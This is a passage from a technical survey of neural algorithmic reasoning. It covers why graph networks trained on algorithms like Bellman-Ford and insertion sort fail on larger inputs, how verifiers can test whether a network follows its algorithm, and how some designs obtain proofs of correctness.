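Schutz and colleagues got ratios of 0.950 with imitation and 0.945 with rewards alone at the same size. On the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of points, networks trained with rewards transferred less well to larger problems. Networks trained on 20 points produced tours of 1,000 points that were 11.8% longer than the best known with imitation and 45.2% longer with rewards. Tours from a standard hand-written method were 12.2% longer.

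He and Vitercik also tried the second stage of Veličković and Blundell's plan. They froze a processor trained on synthetic vertex covers and trained a new encoder on data about Brazilian airports to predict how busy each airport was. Adding the frozen network's output to an ordinary classifier raised the classifier's accuracy from 59% to 81%. The results varied a lot between runs, and a general method for describing nodes, with no algorithm built in, reached 73%.

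### Why accuracy falls on larger graphs

The best network from 2019 predicted the final pointer correctly 96.8% of the time on 20-node graphs, 72.7% on 1,000 nodes and 67.7% on 1,500. Several things go wrong as graphs grow, and they need different fixes.

Some of the numbers fall outside the range covered in training. When Veličković and colleagues combined messages by summing them, the values grew so large at 100 nodes that the error in the predicted distances was infinite. Accuracy also depends on the kinds of graph used in training. A network trained only on random graphs predicted 93.9% of final pointers correctly on new random graphs of 100 nodes, but 65.9% on ladder-shaped graphs. Training on trees instead raised the figure for ladders to 92.6%. Training on larger graphs also helps. A network trained on graphs of 100 nodes predicted 96.3% of final pointers correctly on graphs of 1,000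 nodes.

Mohsenvand distinguishes three further causes. One is that attention spreads its weight over more candidates as the graph grows. If one route has length 3 and its rivals all have length 4, then at a temperature of 0.2 the shortest route gets 99.3% of the weight against one rival, half against 148 rivals, and 13% against 1,000.

The candidates also get closer together as their number grows. With 16 numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, the gap between the two largest averages about 0.06, and with 4,096 it averages about 0.0002. The scores learned by Mohsenvand's softer networks for finding the largest item were off by a few thousandths of the range. Errors that small were not noticeable in training, but they could make a network pick the wrong item among thousands.

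The third cause is that algorithms need more steps on larger graphs, and a network that passes hidden vectors from one step to the next also passes on their errors. In depth-first search, the right pointer's lead in score over a wrong one shrank as the search went deeper, until the network chose the wrong pointer.

In one of Mohsenvand's experiments, a network that learned to count an item's rivals with a soft, averaged count found the largest of 4,096 items only 42% of the time. With the same weights and a hard count, it was right at least 99.96% of the time. It had learned the right comparisons, but the averaging lost their results. The proposed layer therefore counts exactly, passes on only the results of comparisons, and in its strictest form rebuilds its state from the input at every step. The version that scored an average of 97.2% on CLRS-30 does this for only half of its channels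 and carries a state between steps.

Small training graphs may also lack cases that matter at larger sizes. On the task of finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another, Mohsenvand ran several trained networks on small graphs and added the graphs on which their outputs disagreed to the training set. The score at 64 nodes rose from 90.0% to 97.1%. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a finite set of small training graphs is enough for graphs of every size. Most earlier guarantees, including the one from Xu and colleagues, cover only inputs like those in training.

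## Testing whether the trained network still follows the algorithm

Several of the networks described so far gave right answers by a computation their designers had not intended, so a high benchmark score does not show which computation a network performs. A verifier has to look at the steps between input and output. The tests below run roughly from least to most laborious. The first needs only the original algorithm and a way to read the network's intermediate outputs, while the last requires someone to find where the network stores a particular quantity.

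### Comparing layers with the algorithm's steps

The verifier runs the algorithm on the same input as the network and compares their intermediate states. On the four-node graph from the last section, a network that follows Bellman-Ford should give distances of 3 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C after two steps. If it gives 4 for C at that point, it doesn't match the algorithm. Although 4 is the right final answer, the route of that length has three edges, and the algorithm cannot find it in two steps.

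An unrolled solver is trained to get there in fewer layers than the original solver needs iterations, so its iterates should not match the original's. The fair comparison is with the same formula run at the network's learned step sizes and thresholds. If training set only those constants, any gap larger than rounding error is a programming mistake. If training also set the matrices, the verifier can measure how far V is from I − WD at each layer, as Chen and colleagues did.

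In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) made this comparison for a standard network from the CLRS benchmark. Insertion sort moves each item in turn to its place among those already sorted. Each step in the benchmark's hints inserts one item, so a list of 16 takes 15 steps. They trained the network on these hints with the benchmark's official code and recorded the losses on the final answer and on the hints separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the final-answer loss fell quickly, but the hint loss barely moved. Accuracy on a representative hint stayed low at every step of the algorithm.

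Mylonas and Spyropoulos then applied the network's output decoder, which normally runs only after the last step, to the vectors at each earlier step. Of 64 test lists, 13 already decoded to a sorted list at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. They call the network's early arrival at the answer rush-to-output behaviour.

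The network had an easy shortcut available. It passes messages between all pairs of items, and for each item it has to output a pointer to the previous one in sorted order. The previous item is the largest of the smaller items, so the network can find it in a single round by comparing each item with all the others. The loss on the final answer does not favour taking fifteen rounds over one.

The result is evidence against the network following insertion sort, but it does not show what the network does instead. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge this, since they used the decoder at steps where it does not normally run. The test can also err in the other direction, because a hint decoder may fail to read a quantity that the vectors do contain.

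### Comparing with compiled weights

A network that carries out the algorithm exactly is a more detailed reference for comparison. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, built such networks by neural compilation, which sets the weights directly from a program instead of training them. They compiled Bellman-Ford into a graph attention network with about 500 parameters. Each node's vector holds four numbers: its distance, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its route and its own identity. The weights make attention select the neighbour that offers the shortest route, and a node that no route has reached keeps its old state. Saldyt and Kambhampati also extended the weight pattern to the benchmark's usual size, about 5 million parameters, and compiled breadth-first search in the same way.

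Saldyt and Kambhampati compared the compiled networks with networks of the same kind that they had trained normally, using at least 128 samples. On inputs longer than those in training, the trained networks averaged 94.8% accuracy on breadth-first search, 86.6% on Bellman-Ford and 11.8% on depth-first search. In the more accurate ones, the attention pattern resembled the compiled pattern only slightly in the early steps and then diverged. Their predictions of the algorithm's intermediate states were also good only early on. Across the trained networks, accuracy had no strong relationship with either measure of faithfulness, meaning how closely the internal computation matches the algorithm. A verifier therefore cannot use accuracy as a substitute for examining a network's internal computation.

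Compiling the algorithm by hand also revealed a gap in the architecture. In the standard design, edge lengths affect how much attention a node gives each neighbour but never enter the vectors, so the network has no natural place to add up distances. The decoder does receive the edge lengths, and Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that trained networks either leave part of the addition to the decoder or leak the lengths through the attention weights. When they added a path for edge lengths into the vectors, average accuracy on Bellman-Ford rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, although the best runs hardly improved. Someone who wants readable steps should keep the decoder simple and check that the processor can store each quantity the algorithm tracks.

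Hints did not make these networks follow the algorithm. Without them, average accuracy was 98.7% on breadth-first search and 90.1% on Bellman-Ford, at least as good as with them. In 2019 experiments by Veličković and colleagues, hints helped, but the best network combined messages by taking the maximum rather than by attention.

Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that training finds shallow parallel algorithms much more easily than long sequential ones. To test this, they lengthened the hints for breadth-first search so that each step explored one neighbour, and it still reached 92.9%. Depth-first search with simplified hints stayed at 11.7%. Insertion sort fits the pattern, since it is a sequential procedure for a task that a network can do in parallel.

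Training also failed to find a small exact solution. In 1,024 attempts with four-number vectors and the extra path for edge lengths, networks averaged 74.4% accuracy on Bellman-Ford, and the best reached 88.8%. When training started from the compiled weights, it lowered average accuracy to between 80% and 83%, with wide variation between runs. A builder who compiles an algorithm into part of a larger network should freeze that part or test it again after every round of training.

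A mismatch with the compiled network is, on its own, weak evidence that the trained network has stopped following the algorithm, because many different settings of the weights can carry out the same algorithm.

### Plotting the objective layer by layer

If the algorithm minimises something, the verifier can compute that quantity after every layer. ISTA never raises its objective F, so a rise shows that the layers are not iterations of ISTA. A network trained only on final answers can raise F, as in the case of a two-layer network for the small dictionary from the section on unrolling. For the input (1, 0), F is 0.5 at the start and 0.095 at the Lasso solution (0.9, 0, 0).

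Suppose training gives the first layer a step of 3 and no threshold, and the second a step of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.868. The first layer outputs (3, 0, 1.8), where F is 6.26, and the second turns this into (0.9, 0, 0), the exact solution. The training loss depends only on the second layer's output, so it is as low as it would be for a network that reduced F at every layer, and training does not correct the first layer's estimate. The plot shows the problem, because F rises twelvefold before it falls. On the input (2, 0), the same network returns (2.67, −0.28, 0.33), but the solution is (1.9, 0, 0).

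*Unrolled Graph Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2025) addresses this drift by adding training constraints that require the gradient of the objective, which is zero at a solution, to shrink on average from layer to layer. *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023) uses either this constraint or one that requires the distance to the solution to shrink. It also adds random noise to each layer's input during training, so that the layer has to make progress from inputs other than the ones earlier layers produce.

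A verifier should still expect occasional rises in networks trained this way. In *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026), each layer meets its constraint only with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 5% and the network has 16 layers, the chance that every layer meets its constraint can be as low as 0.95^16, or 44%. The failures do not accumulate, because each later layer that meets its constraint shrinks the error it receives by a constant factor. If each layer halves the error, a mistake at layer 5 is about 2,000 times smaller by layer 16. Rises near the output deserve the most attention because few or no layers remain to shrink them.

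The plot can also raise a false alarm. For example, the earlier solver whose thresholds fall to zero ends near 1 instead of the Lasso's 0.9, so its F drops to about 0.095 and then climbs slowly to 0.1, although the network is doing exactly what its designer wanted. When every layer has its own weights, there may be no single objective to plot, and Monga and colleagues warn that such networks may lose the original algorithm's convergence guarantees. A steadily falling curve also does not identify the algorithm, since any competent solver would produce one.

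### Testing on larger and structured inputs

Testing on larger inputs reveals computations that work only at the training size. Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks for depth-first search scored about 99% on the lengths they were trained on, so the change in length caused the 11.8% result.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a second network, Discrete Neural Insertion Sort, to pass this test by following the algorithm's steps. The items form a chain, and each has a number and one of six states, such as "the item now being inserted", "the item to its left" or "no current role". In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the 3 swaps places with the 6 and then the 4, and stops after being compared with the 2. Ordinary code compares neighbouring numbers, and learned parts decide whether two neighbours swap and which state each item takes next. After every step, the network converts each item's vector back into a four-bit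 code for its state, so only the states and the numbers carry over to the next step. An extra node reads all the edges and signals to every item whether the current insertion has finished, because distant items could not get this information from their neighbours.

The network was trained only on lists of 16 items, but it sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 items, and every item's state matched the reference. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed the additional node's training signal for whether an insertion had ended, the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16. That version still had the chain, the exact comparisons and hints for every state and number. The result shows that a trained network can follow a sequential algorithm, but only after the designers had supplied most of it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that the design works only for insertion sort.

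The results for 128 items also may not extend to lists of any length, because the additional node attends to all the edges. A list of 16 has 30 edges and a list of 128 has 254, so on a long enough list the node could suffer from the spreading of attention that Mohsenvand described.

A verifier can also vary properties of the input other than its size. Many algorithms respond to certain input changes in a known way, so a verifier can test a network without computing the right answer. Multiplying every edge length by ten, for example, multiplies Bellman-Ford's distances by ten and leaves its pointers unchanged. The symmetries of factor graphs discussed earlier can also serve as checks. A network that fails one of these checks is certainly not following the algorithm.

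### Checking that a learned part keeps its assumed property

Some designs rely on a theorem that holds only if a learned part has a certain mathematical property. Plug-and-play solvers are the best-developed case. The soft-thresholding step that their denoisers replace is a proximal operator, which *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers* (2026) defines as

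prox(x) = the z that minimises h(z) + ‖z − x‖² / (2γ),

where h is a penalty and γ is a positive constant. The result lowers h while staying close to x. If the trained denoiser is also a proximal operator, the solver becomes a classical algorithm again. The function it minimises is generally not convex, as *Proximal Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play Optimization with Nonconvex Regularization* (2022) points out, so it may have several local minima.

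A smooth denoiser is a proximal operator of some function exactly when, at every possible input, its Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. *Learning Cocoercive Conservative Denoisers via Helmholtz Decomposition for Poisson Inverse Problems* (2025) credits this mathematical test to Gribonval and Nikolova.

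A two-pixel image illustrates both ways of failing. Suppose each output pixel is 0.8 times its own input plus 0.2 times the other. The Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues 1 and 0.6, so this denoiser passes. If only the first output depends on the other pixel's input, the Jacobian is not symmetric, and no penalty h could produce that denoiser. If the weights are instead 0.4 on a pixel's own input and 0.6 on the other, the Jacobian is symmetric but has an eigenvalue of −0.2. This denoiser makes the darker pixel the brighter one, and the negative eigenvalue means it cannot be a proximal operator.

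For a real photograph, the Jacobian J is too large to write out. The verifier can instead draw random directions u and v and compare u·Jv with v·Ju, which are equal if J is symmetric. The verifier can then estimate the smallest eigenvalue by repeated multiplication. The best images to test are the ones the solver passes to the denoiser while it runs, because they may look unlike the noisy photographs used in training.

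How much checking a denoiser needs depends on its construction. *Domain Adaptation of Mismatched Proximal Denoiser for Plug-and-Play Image Reconstruction* (2026) describes learned proximal networks. Their architecture makes them proximal operators because, like Melnyk and Neumayer's denoiser, they output the gradient of a convex function. According to *Learning Affine-Equivariant Proximal Operators* (2026), designers enforce the convexity with nonnegative weights and suitable activation functions, but adding normalization steps means the network is no longer such a gradient. A routine change could therefore remove the property without any error message.

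A gradient-step denoiser has the form D(x) = x − ∇g(x), where g is a learned function. Its Jacobian is automatically symmetric, and D is a proximal operator if ∇g is a contraction, meaning that ∇g always shrinks differences between inputs. *From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser* (2025) fine-tunes a trained denoiser towards this condition. But as *A relaxed proximal gradient descent algorithm for convergent plug-and-play with proximal denoiser* (2023) describes, the training only penalises large amplification at sampled images, so the amplification still has to be measured afterwards.

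A denoiser can pass the test at every image and still be useless. For example, one that always returns the same picture has a Jacobian of zeros, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The test shows that the denoiser corresponds to some penalty, but the verifier still has to check whether that penalty describes clean images.

### Altering an internal state

A network could report every hint correctly and still compute its answer another way, because the hints are only additional outputs. To rule this out, the verifier changes a quantity inside the network and checks that the answer changes as it would if the network were following the algorithm.

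In the four-node graph, A holds a distance of 3 after step 2. If the verifier replaces it with 2, Bellman-Ford would finish with the wrong distances, 2 for A and 3 for C, and a network that follows it should do the same. If the verifier replaces the 3 with 6, Bellman-Ford would return A to 3 at step 3 and bring C to its correct distance of 4 at step 4, one step late. A network that computed C's distance another way would output 4 at step 3.

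Setting A's distance to 2 is easy when the network's state is a plain number. When the state is a long vector, the verifier can run a second input in which A's distance is 2 at that step and copy A's vector into the original run, but the vector may carry other information as well. It helps to know exactly which connections handle the distance.

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, developed a way to find them, adapted from research on language models. It looks for a circuit, a small set of connections between neurons that accounts for the network's behaviour. The direct way to judge a connection is to remove it and measure how much the output changes, but this needs a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a normal input and a corrupted version of it:

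score of the connection from i to j = (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) × ∂L/∂ψⱼ.

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are neuron i's activations on the normal and corrupted inputs, and the last factor is how sensitive L, the difference between the two outputs, is to neuron j. Computing the scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A more careful version averages the sensitivity over several inputs between the corrupted and normal ones. In a graph network, every neuron has an activation at each node, so MINAR averages the scores over nodes and then over graphs. It then goes through the connections from highest score to lowest. For each connection, it adds to the circuit the highest-scoring input-to-output path that contains it. The circuit is therefore always connected, and the verifier can run it as a small network.

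He and colleagues tried this on a two-layer network trained to carry out two steps of Bellman-Ford. The training set had a few graphs of up to six nodes, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed unnecessary ones towards zero. To corrupt the inputs, they set every edge length to zero and swapped the starting values of the source and the other nodes. MINAR found a circuit of ten connections out of 18,240, matching the minimum that Nerem and colleagues had predicted in earlier theoretical work. On 300 test graphs of up to 200 nodes, the ten connections alone had a relative error of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full network. The network without those ten had an error of about 21,871.

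The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, but the final ten-connection circuit did not work on its own until about epoch 3,000. The network needed 73 connections at epoch 1,000 and 31 at epoch 2,000. He and colleagues interpret this as the penalty gradually condensing a circuit that already generalised. In a variant where nodes did not send messages to themselves, the smallest circuit appeared only at around epoch 18,000. Two networks with the same test error can therefore differ greatly in how many connections a person has to inspect, so training after the error levels off may be worthwhile even if it only shrinks the circuit.

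They also trained a network to do breadth-first search alongside Bellman-Ford, reporting which nodes the source can reach. It scored 100% on the test graphs. But its circuit of 11 connections was almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit, and it computed reachability as

2.6463 − 0.2927 × (internal distance),

calling a node reachable if the result was positive. The internal distance therefore has to stay below about 9.04. Whether one can reach a node does not depend on the length of the roads, so sufficiently long edges should make this network call a reachable node unreachable. The test set contained graphs more than thirty times the size of those in training, but apparently no such case. Multiplying all the edge lengths would probably have exposed the shortcut, and the circuit shows why that would be a good thing to try.

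MINAR's results are harder to interpret for a network that handles seven algorithms. The circuits it finds contain under 1% of the 99,712 connections in the network's shared processor, and those for related tasks, such as the three that use edge lengths, overlap heavily, but He and colleagues did not identify an algorithm from them. The network also got only 36.4% of depth-first search right on larger graphs. A circuit can account well for a network's behaviour even when the network does not follow the intended algorithm.

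### What passing every test leaves open

All of these tests check only a sample of the possible inputs. If a network departs from its algorithm on one graph in a thousand, a test on 300 random graphs will miss this about 74% of the time. If it departs only on graphs with some rare feature, random tests may never reveal the error, and larger test sets will help only if they include such graphs.

The parts of the network outside the circuit also remain unexplained. In He and colleagues' clearest case, the error changed from 0.0578 to 0.0545 when only the ten connections ran, so the other 18,230 do affect the output. Their average effect is tiny, but the tests don't show how large it could be on a particular input. The builder can avoid this problem by deleting them and using the ten connections as the finished network. Few networks have a circuit small enough for that, so the verifier usually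 needs an argument from the weights that covers untested inputs.

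## Proving that the trained network computes the algorithm

Inputs can be of any size, so a proof about a trained network has to cover an unlimited number of cases with a finite number of checks. Some designers make this possible by allowing the network only a finite number of states. Others choose the training examples so that only the intended algorithm fits them well, or extract a small program from the trained network and reason about the program. Each approach aims for a certificate, which is a proof, or a check that amounts to one, that the network's output matches a stated algorithm.

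### Limiting the network to a finite set of states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained a graph network in which every node and edge is in one of a few states, such as "not yet reached" or "finished". After each step, the network scores each possible state and keeps only the highest-scoring one. Training can't adjust weights through such an abrupt choice, so it starts with a soft mixture of states and lowers a temperature from 3 to 0.01 until the mixture is practically a single state.

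Attention hardens in the same way, so each node in the finished network receives a message from exactly one neighbour, the one with the highest attention score. This avoids the spreading of attention that Mohsenvand found on large graphs, but a node can no longer average its neighbours' values in a single step.

Edge lengths and distances can take any value, so the network stores them separately as plain numbers. They influence the states in only one way. The edge with the best number (the smallest, say) gets a mark that can raise its attention score. To change the numbers, the network uses three switches, each either 0 or 1, which it sets according to the states. The rule for the number on the edge from node i to node j is

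s_ij ← inc(e_ij) + keep(e_ij) · s_ij + push(x_i) · s_i,

where e_ij is the edge's state, x_i is the node's state and s_i is the node's own number. A similar rule lets a node collect numbers from its edges.

These switches are enough for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes by finishing the nodes in order of their distance from the source. On the four-node graph from earlier, the edges from S give distances of 4 to A and 1 to B, so B finishes first. B then pushes its distance onto its outgoing edges, which raises the edge to A from 2 to 3 and the edge to C from 5 to 6. The smallest distance to an unfinished node is now 3, so A finishes next and raises its edge to C from 1 to 4. C then finishes at distance 4, since the route through A is shorter than the direct route from B, which has length 6. The learned parts only decide when to push, and ordinary addition updates the edges.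 B also has to change state after pushing, or its edges would grow at every step.

This design makes a proof possible because a node's next state depends only on its current state and the state of the one neighbour it attends to. A network with three node states, two edge states and one attention head therefore has 3 × 3 = 9 cases for the nodes. An edge's next state depends on its current state and on what the node at each end sent along it, either one of the three node states or nothing, which adds 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 cases. The verifier can run the network on all 41 cases and compare the results with the algorithm's rules. These cases cover every graph, whatever its size.

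The verifier also needs to check the attention scores. Each score depends on the states of the sender, the receiver and the edge, and on whether the edge has the mark, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 scores in this example. The scores must rank the senders as the algorithm requires, and the mark must always raise the score, so that the numbers are only used to choose between senders whose states rank equally. The verifier should also confirm in the code that the mark goes to the best edge among equally ranked senders. If it went to the best edge overall, two preferred senders might both lack it and tie.

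Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked the state transitions of their trained networks by hand and concluded that the networks follow their algorithms on graphs of any size. They trained on six problems, including breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and Prim's, using graphs of at most 16 nodes and 1,000 updates per problem. On test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, every answer was completely correct across five training runs. A pointer graph network trained for comparison got 84.5% of the shortest-path pointers right at 1,600 nodes but got no graph completely right. A single network trained on all six problems also had perfect scores. Without the conversion to states, the scores fell to the level of ordinary networks or below.

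The proof covers individual steps, and in the experiments the network ran for exactly as many steps as the real algorithm. Using it on a new graph therefore requires a stopping rule, such as stopping when every node is finished. Training is also not guaranteed to find a correct network, but the check would detect a failure.

The method relies on hints. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks for breadth-first search without them, none reached a perfect validation score. The best networks used their k states to number the layers of nodes around the source, which worked up to distance k and then failed. More states would have raised the validation score without producing a general algorithm. They suggest using as few states as possible. With two node states and two edge states, the network has too few to number the layers, and they argue that a perfect score on varied enough validation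 graphs then implies correct answers on graphs of every size.

### Low loss on a chosen training set

A network can keep its continuous vectors and still have a certificate if low loss on certain examples leaves no other way to set the weights. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved such a result for Bellman-Ford. Their simplest example is a network with five parameters that carries out one step:

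h_v = σ(p · min over u of σ(a·x_u + b·w_uv + c) + q).

Here x_u is the current distance of neighbour u, w_uv is the length of the edge, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. When p is positive and σ has no effect, the formula simplifies to the minimum of pa·x_u + pb·w_uv + (pc + q). This is a Bellman-Ford step exactly when pa = 1, pb = 1 and pc + q = 0.

Eight small graphs are enough to enforce these conditions. Four are single edges of different lengths from the source. The source's distance is 0, so the correct answer is the edge's length, and matching it at several lengths forces pb to 1 and pc + q to 0. The other four are two-edge paths on which the middle node already has its distance and the second edge has length 0. Matching the correct distances on these paths forces pa to 1. If the error at every node of the eight graphs is below ε/20, then on any graph, a computed distance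 that should be x is within ε(x + 1) of x.

The main theorem covers networks with L layers that compute K steps of Bellman-Ford. Nodes combine messages by taking the minimum, and two learned modules with m layers of weights each handle the messages and the updates. The training loss is the average absolute error plus a penalty η for every weight that isn't zero. The training set consists mostly of paths with K + 1 edges, nearly all of length 0, plus three other small graphs. Let M be the total number of nodes in the training set that the source can reach. If

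0 < ε < η < 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K))

and the loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, then on every graph the network's output is between (1 − Mε) and (1 + Mε) times the correct K-step distance.

The proof starts by counting weights. A network can carry out K steps perfectly with mL + mK + K nonzero weights, and no network with fewer can fit the training set well. The lowest possible loss is therefore η(mL + mK + K). Because ε is smaller than η, a network within ε of this minimum cannot have even one extra nonzero weight. With so few weights, each step reduces to

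h_v = μ · min over u of (h_u + ν·w_uv),

with just two numbers, μ and ν, to determine. The long paths determine them. On a path whose nonzero edges have lengths 3 and 5, the far end should be at distance 8, and a step that stretched the second edge by 10% would give 8.5. The factor M appears in the bound because the loss is an average over M nodes, and the whole error could fall on one of them.

For two steps, two layers and modules with two layers of weights, the count is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which is the size of the circuit MINAR found in its two-step Bellman-Ford network. In this case Mε must be less than 1/20, so any network that meets the theorem's conditions is accurate to within 5% on every graph.

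A verifier can use the theorem by computing the loss and comparing it with the known minimum, without knowing how training went. Ordinary training can't minimise the number of nonzero weights, because that number doesn't change smoothly. Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the absolute size of the weights, and they report that the resulting networks extrapolate well. Such training can leave many weights tiny but not zero. A builder who wants the guarantee should set those to exactly zero and recompute the loss.

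Wittig and colleagues reduced the training set to K + 1 path graphs and replaced the count with a smooth penalty, a weighted sum of the weights' absolute sizes. They proved that if the loss is within ε of its minimum, and ε is below 1/2, then every K-step distance x is correct to within ε(x + 1). With ε = 0.01, a distance of 4 would be off by at most 0.05. The theorem needs a more restricted network, with exactly K layers and a single number for each node's combined message. The penalty and the training edge lengths must also grow exponentially with K. If the lengths only doubled with each step, a 30-step network would need edges more than 500 million times longer than a one-step network would. Wittig and colleagues outline ways around this, but their experiments used only two and three steps.

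In those experiments, the error did not grow between test graphs of 64 and 1,024 nodes. At 64 nodes it was about 0.003, compared with 0.84 to 0.97 for a network that could not tell which node was the source.

They also prove a more general theorem. It requires a measure of distance between graphs, chosen so that neither the algorithm's answer nor the network's output changes quickly between nearby graphs. Suppose both change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every possible graph lies within 0.01 of some training graph, and the network is accurate to 0.01 on the training graphs. Then the network's output on a new graph is within 0.02 of its output on the nearest training graph. That output is within 0.01 of the correct answer for the training graph, which is within 0.02 of the correct answer for the new graph. The total error is at most 0.05. A penalty in the training loss keeps the network's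 output from changing too fast.

This approach works only if a finite set of training graphs can come close to every other graph. Such a set exists for networks that combine messages by the minimum, maximum or mean, because a thousand identical messages have the same effect as one. Bellman-Ford falls in this class, as does a truncated version of PageRank, which scores a web page by the scores of its neighbours. With a damping factor of 0.85, K steps come within 0.85^K of the full answer on a graph of any size, so 29 layers bring the truncation error below 0.01.

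The theorem doesn't cover networks that add up messages if nodes can have any number of neighbours. Such a network can count a node's neighbours, and nodes with 1,000 and 1,001 neighbours need different answers. If answers change slowly with the distance between inputs, these two nodes can't be close, so every possible count needs its own training example.

For most algorithms, the general theorem shows that a suitable training set exists but gives no practical way to find it. Neither this theorem nor the shortest-path theorems show that gradient descent will reach the required loss. The shortest-path guarantees also cover only a fixed number of steps, although the graph can have any number of nodes. On the four-node graph, even a perfectly certified two-step network would output 5 for C instead of 4.

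### Extracting a program and proving it correct

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, allow a computation of any length by moving most of the memory outside the network. A small network, the controller, moves around an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, it reads the symbol x in its cell, writes a symbol there, and then moves or stops. Its own memory is a short vector h, and it has three learned matrices for each symbol:

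new memory = A[x]h, scores for symbols = B[x]h, scores for moves = C[x]h.

The controller takes the action with the highest score. It learns from traces of a hand-written program, which record the symbol the program read, the symbol it wrote and the move it made at every step. The traces omit the program's internal state, so the controller has to learn what to remember. Traces therefore provide less information than hints that include the state, but much more than final answers do.

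The most ambitious task was a universal interpreter for Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules and can carry out any algorithm. The interpreter reads the table from the grid and follows it, so the same controller can run a new program when someone writes a different table there. The task has nine symbols and eight moves, and the controller's memory has 15 numbers, which gives 9 × 15 × (9 + 15 + 8) + 15 = 4,335 parameters.

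Papazov and colleagues trained it on 75 traces from five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. They then tested it on those five programs and five new ones, with inputs of 500 symbols. It matched every action of the hand-written interpreter, including on a run of 15,316,822 steps.

#### Why long tests are not enough

Passing tests on long inputs does not prove that a controller is correct. After training on binary addition with numbers of up to three digits, controllers from all nine training set-ups passed tests on random 5,000-digit numbers, but only five of the nine also passed on numbers made of one repeated digit, such as all ones. Papazov and colleagues also built by hand a 14-state controller that matches the correct program on every pair of numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones, so training on every short example could not have ruled it out.

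No method can calculate, for every pair of controllers, a sufficient test length, meaning a length such that controllers that agree on all inputs up to it agree on every input. For any computer program N, one can build two controllers that both simulate N for as many steps as their input has symbols. They finish with different actions if N stops within that time and with the same action otherwise, so they agree on every input exactly when N runs forever. A way to calculate a sufficient test length would therefore settle whether any given program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. A proof of correctness has to rely on the structure of the particular controller.

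The network is too large to examine directly, because 15 single-precision numbers can take about 10^144 combinations of values. Papazov and colleagues therefore extract a much smaller table of rules from it.

#### Two ways to extract the rules

One method runs the trained controller on sample inputs, records its memory vectors, and links every pair closer than some distance. Each linked group becomes a state. If two vectors in one group lead to different actions on the same symbol, the distance was too large, so the method halves it and starts again. If they lead to different groups, it merges those groups. For the interpreter, 100 runs gave 49 states, and combining those that behave identically left 44. The state table stopped changing after the 23rd run.

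The other method uses a version of the controller in which every column of A, B and C is a set of probabilities. After normal training, the controller is trained for 5,000 more updates with an added penalty for each column, equal to 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. The penalty is 0.18 for a column of 0.9 and 0.1, and zero only when one entry is 1. Its strength grows from 10^−5 to 10^5 over these updates. Taking the largest entry in each column then gives the table. Papazov and colleagues call this annealing. They couldn't train this version on decimal arithmetic, so they used it for only three of the five tasks.

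| Task | States in the hand-written program | Grouping vectors: states / finite checks | Annealing: states / finite checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 / 50 | 17 / 52 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 / 130 | 52 / 201 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 / 266 | none |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 / 1,509 | none |
| Universal interpreter | 15 | 44 / 160 | 28 / 162 |

#### The eight proofs

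Each of the eight extracted tables has its own proof that it behaves exactly like the hand-written program on every valid input. The tables have more states than the programs, so a verifier can't simply match them state by state. Instead, the proofs divide each run into phases according to what the program is doing.

For binary addition, the program adds the second number to the first one digit at a time, starting from the right. When it adds 10 to 11 (2 and 3), the running total starts at 3, stays at 3 after the first digit, and becomes 5 after the second. After k digits, the total is the first number plus the value of the last k digits of the second, and this holds for numbers of any length. In one of the 27 phases, the program is about to add a 1 to a digit of the total. If the digit is 0, the program writes 1 and moves down. If it is 1, the program writes 0 and moves left to carry. In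 this phase, the table from grouped vectors is in state 10 and the annealed table is in state 1, and both respond as the program does.

The verifier compares the program with the table for every symbol that can occur in each phase, and checks that each action leads to the right next phase. If all the comparisons hold, the program and the table match at every step. For the table built from grouped vectors, this takes 50 comparisons. A separate argument shows that the phases cover everything that can happen in a valid sum, for example that a carry always reaches a 0 or a blank cell.

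GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked them. Published code checks the finite comparisons. The arguments that the phases cover every valid run are written in ordinary mathematical prose, so anyone who relies on a certificate should have someone else read that part.

#### What the network itself still needs

The eight proofs are about the tables. To extend them to the trained networks, Papazov and colleagues need assumptions that they support with tests but do not prove.

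A table made by grouping vectors relies on the assumption that no valid run, however long, would change it. The table stayed the same for the last 77 of 100 runs, which is evidence for the assumption but doesn't prove it.

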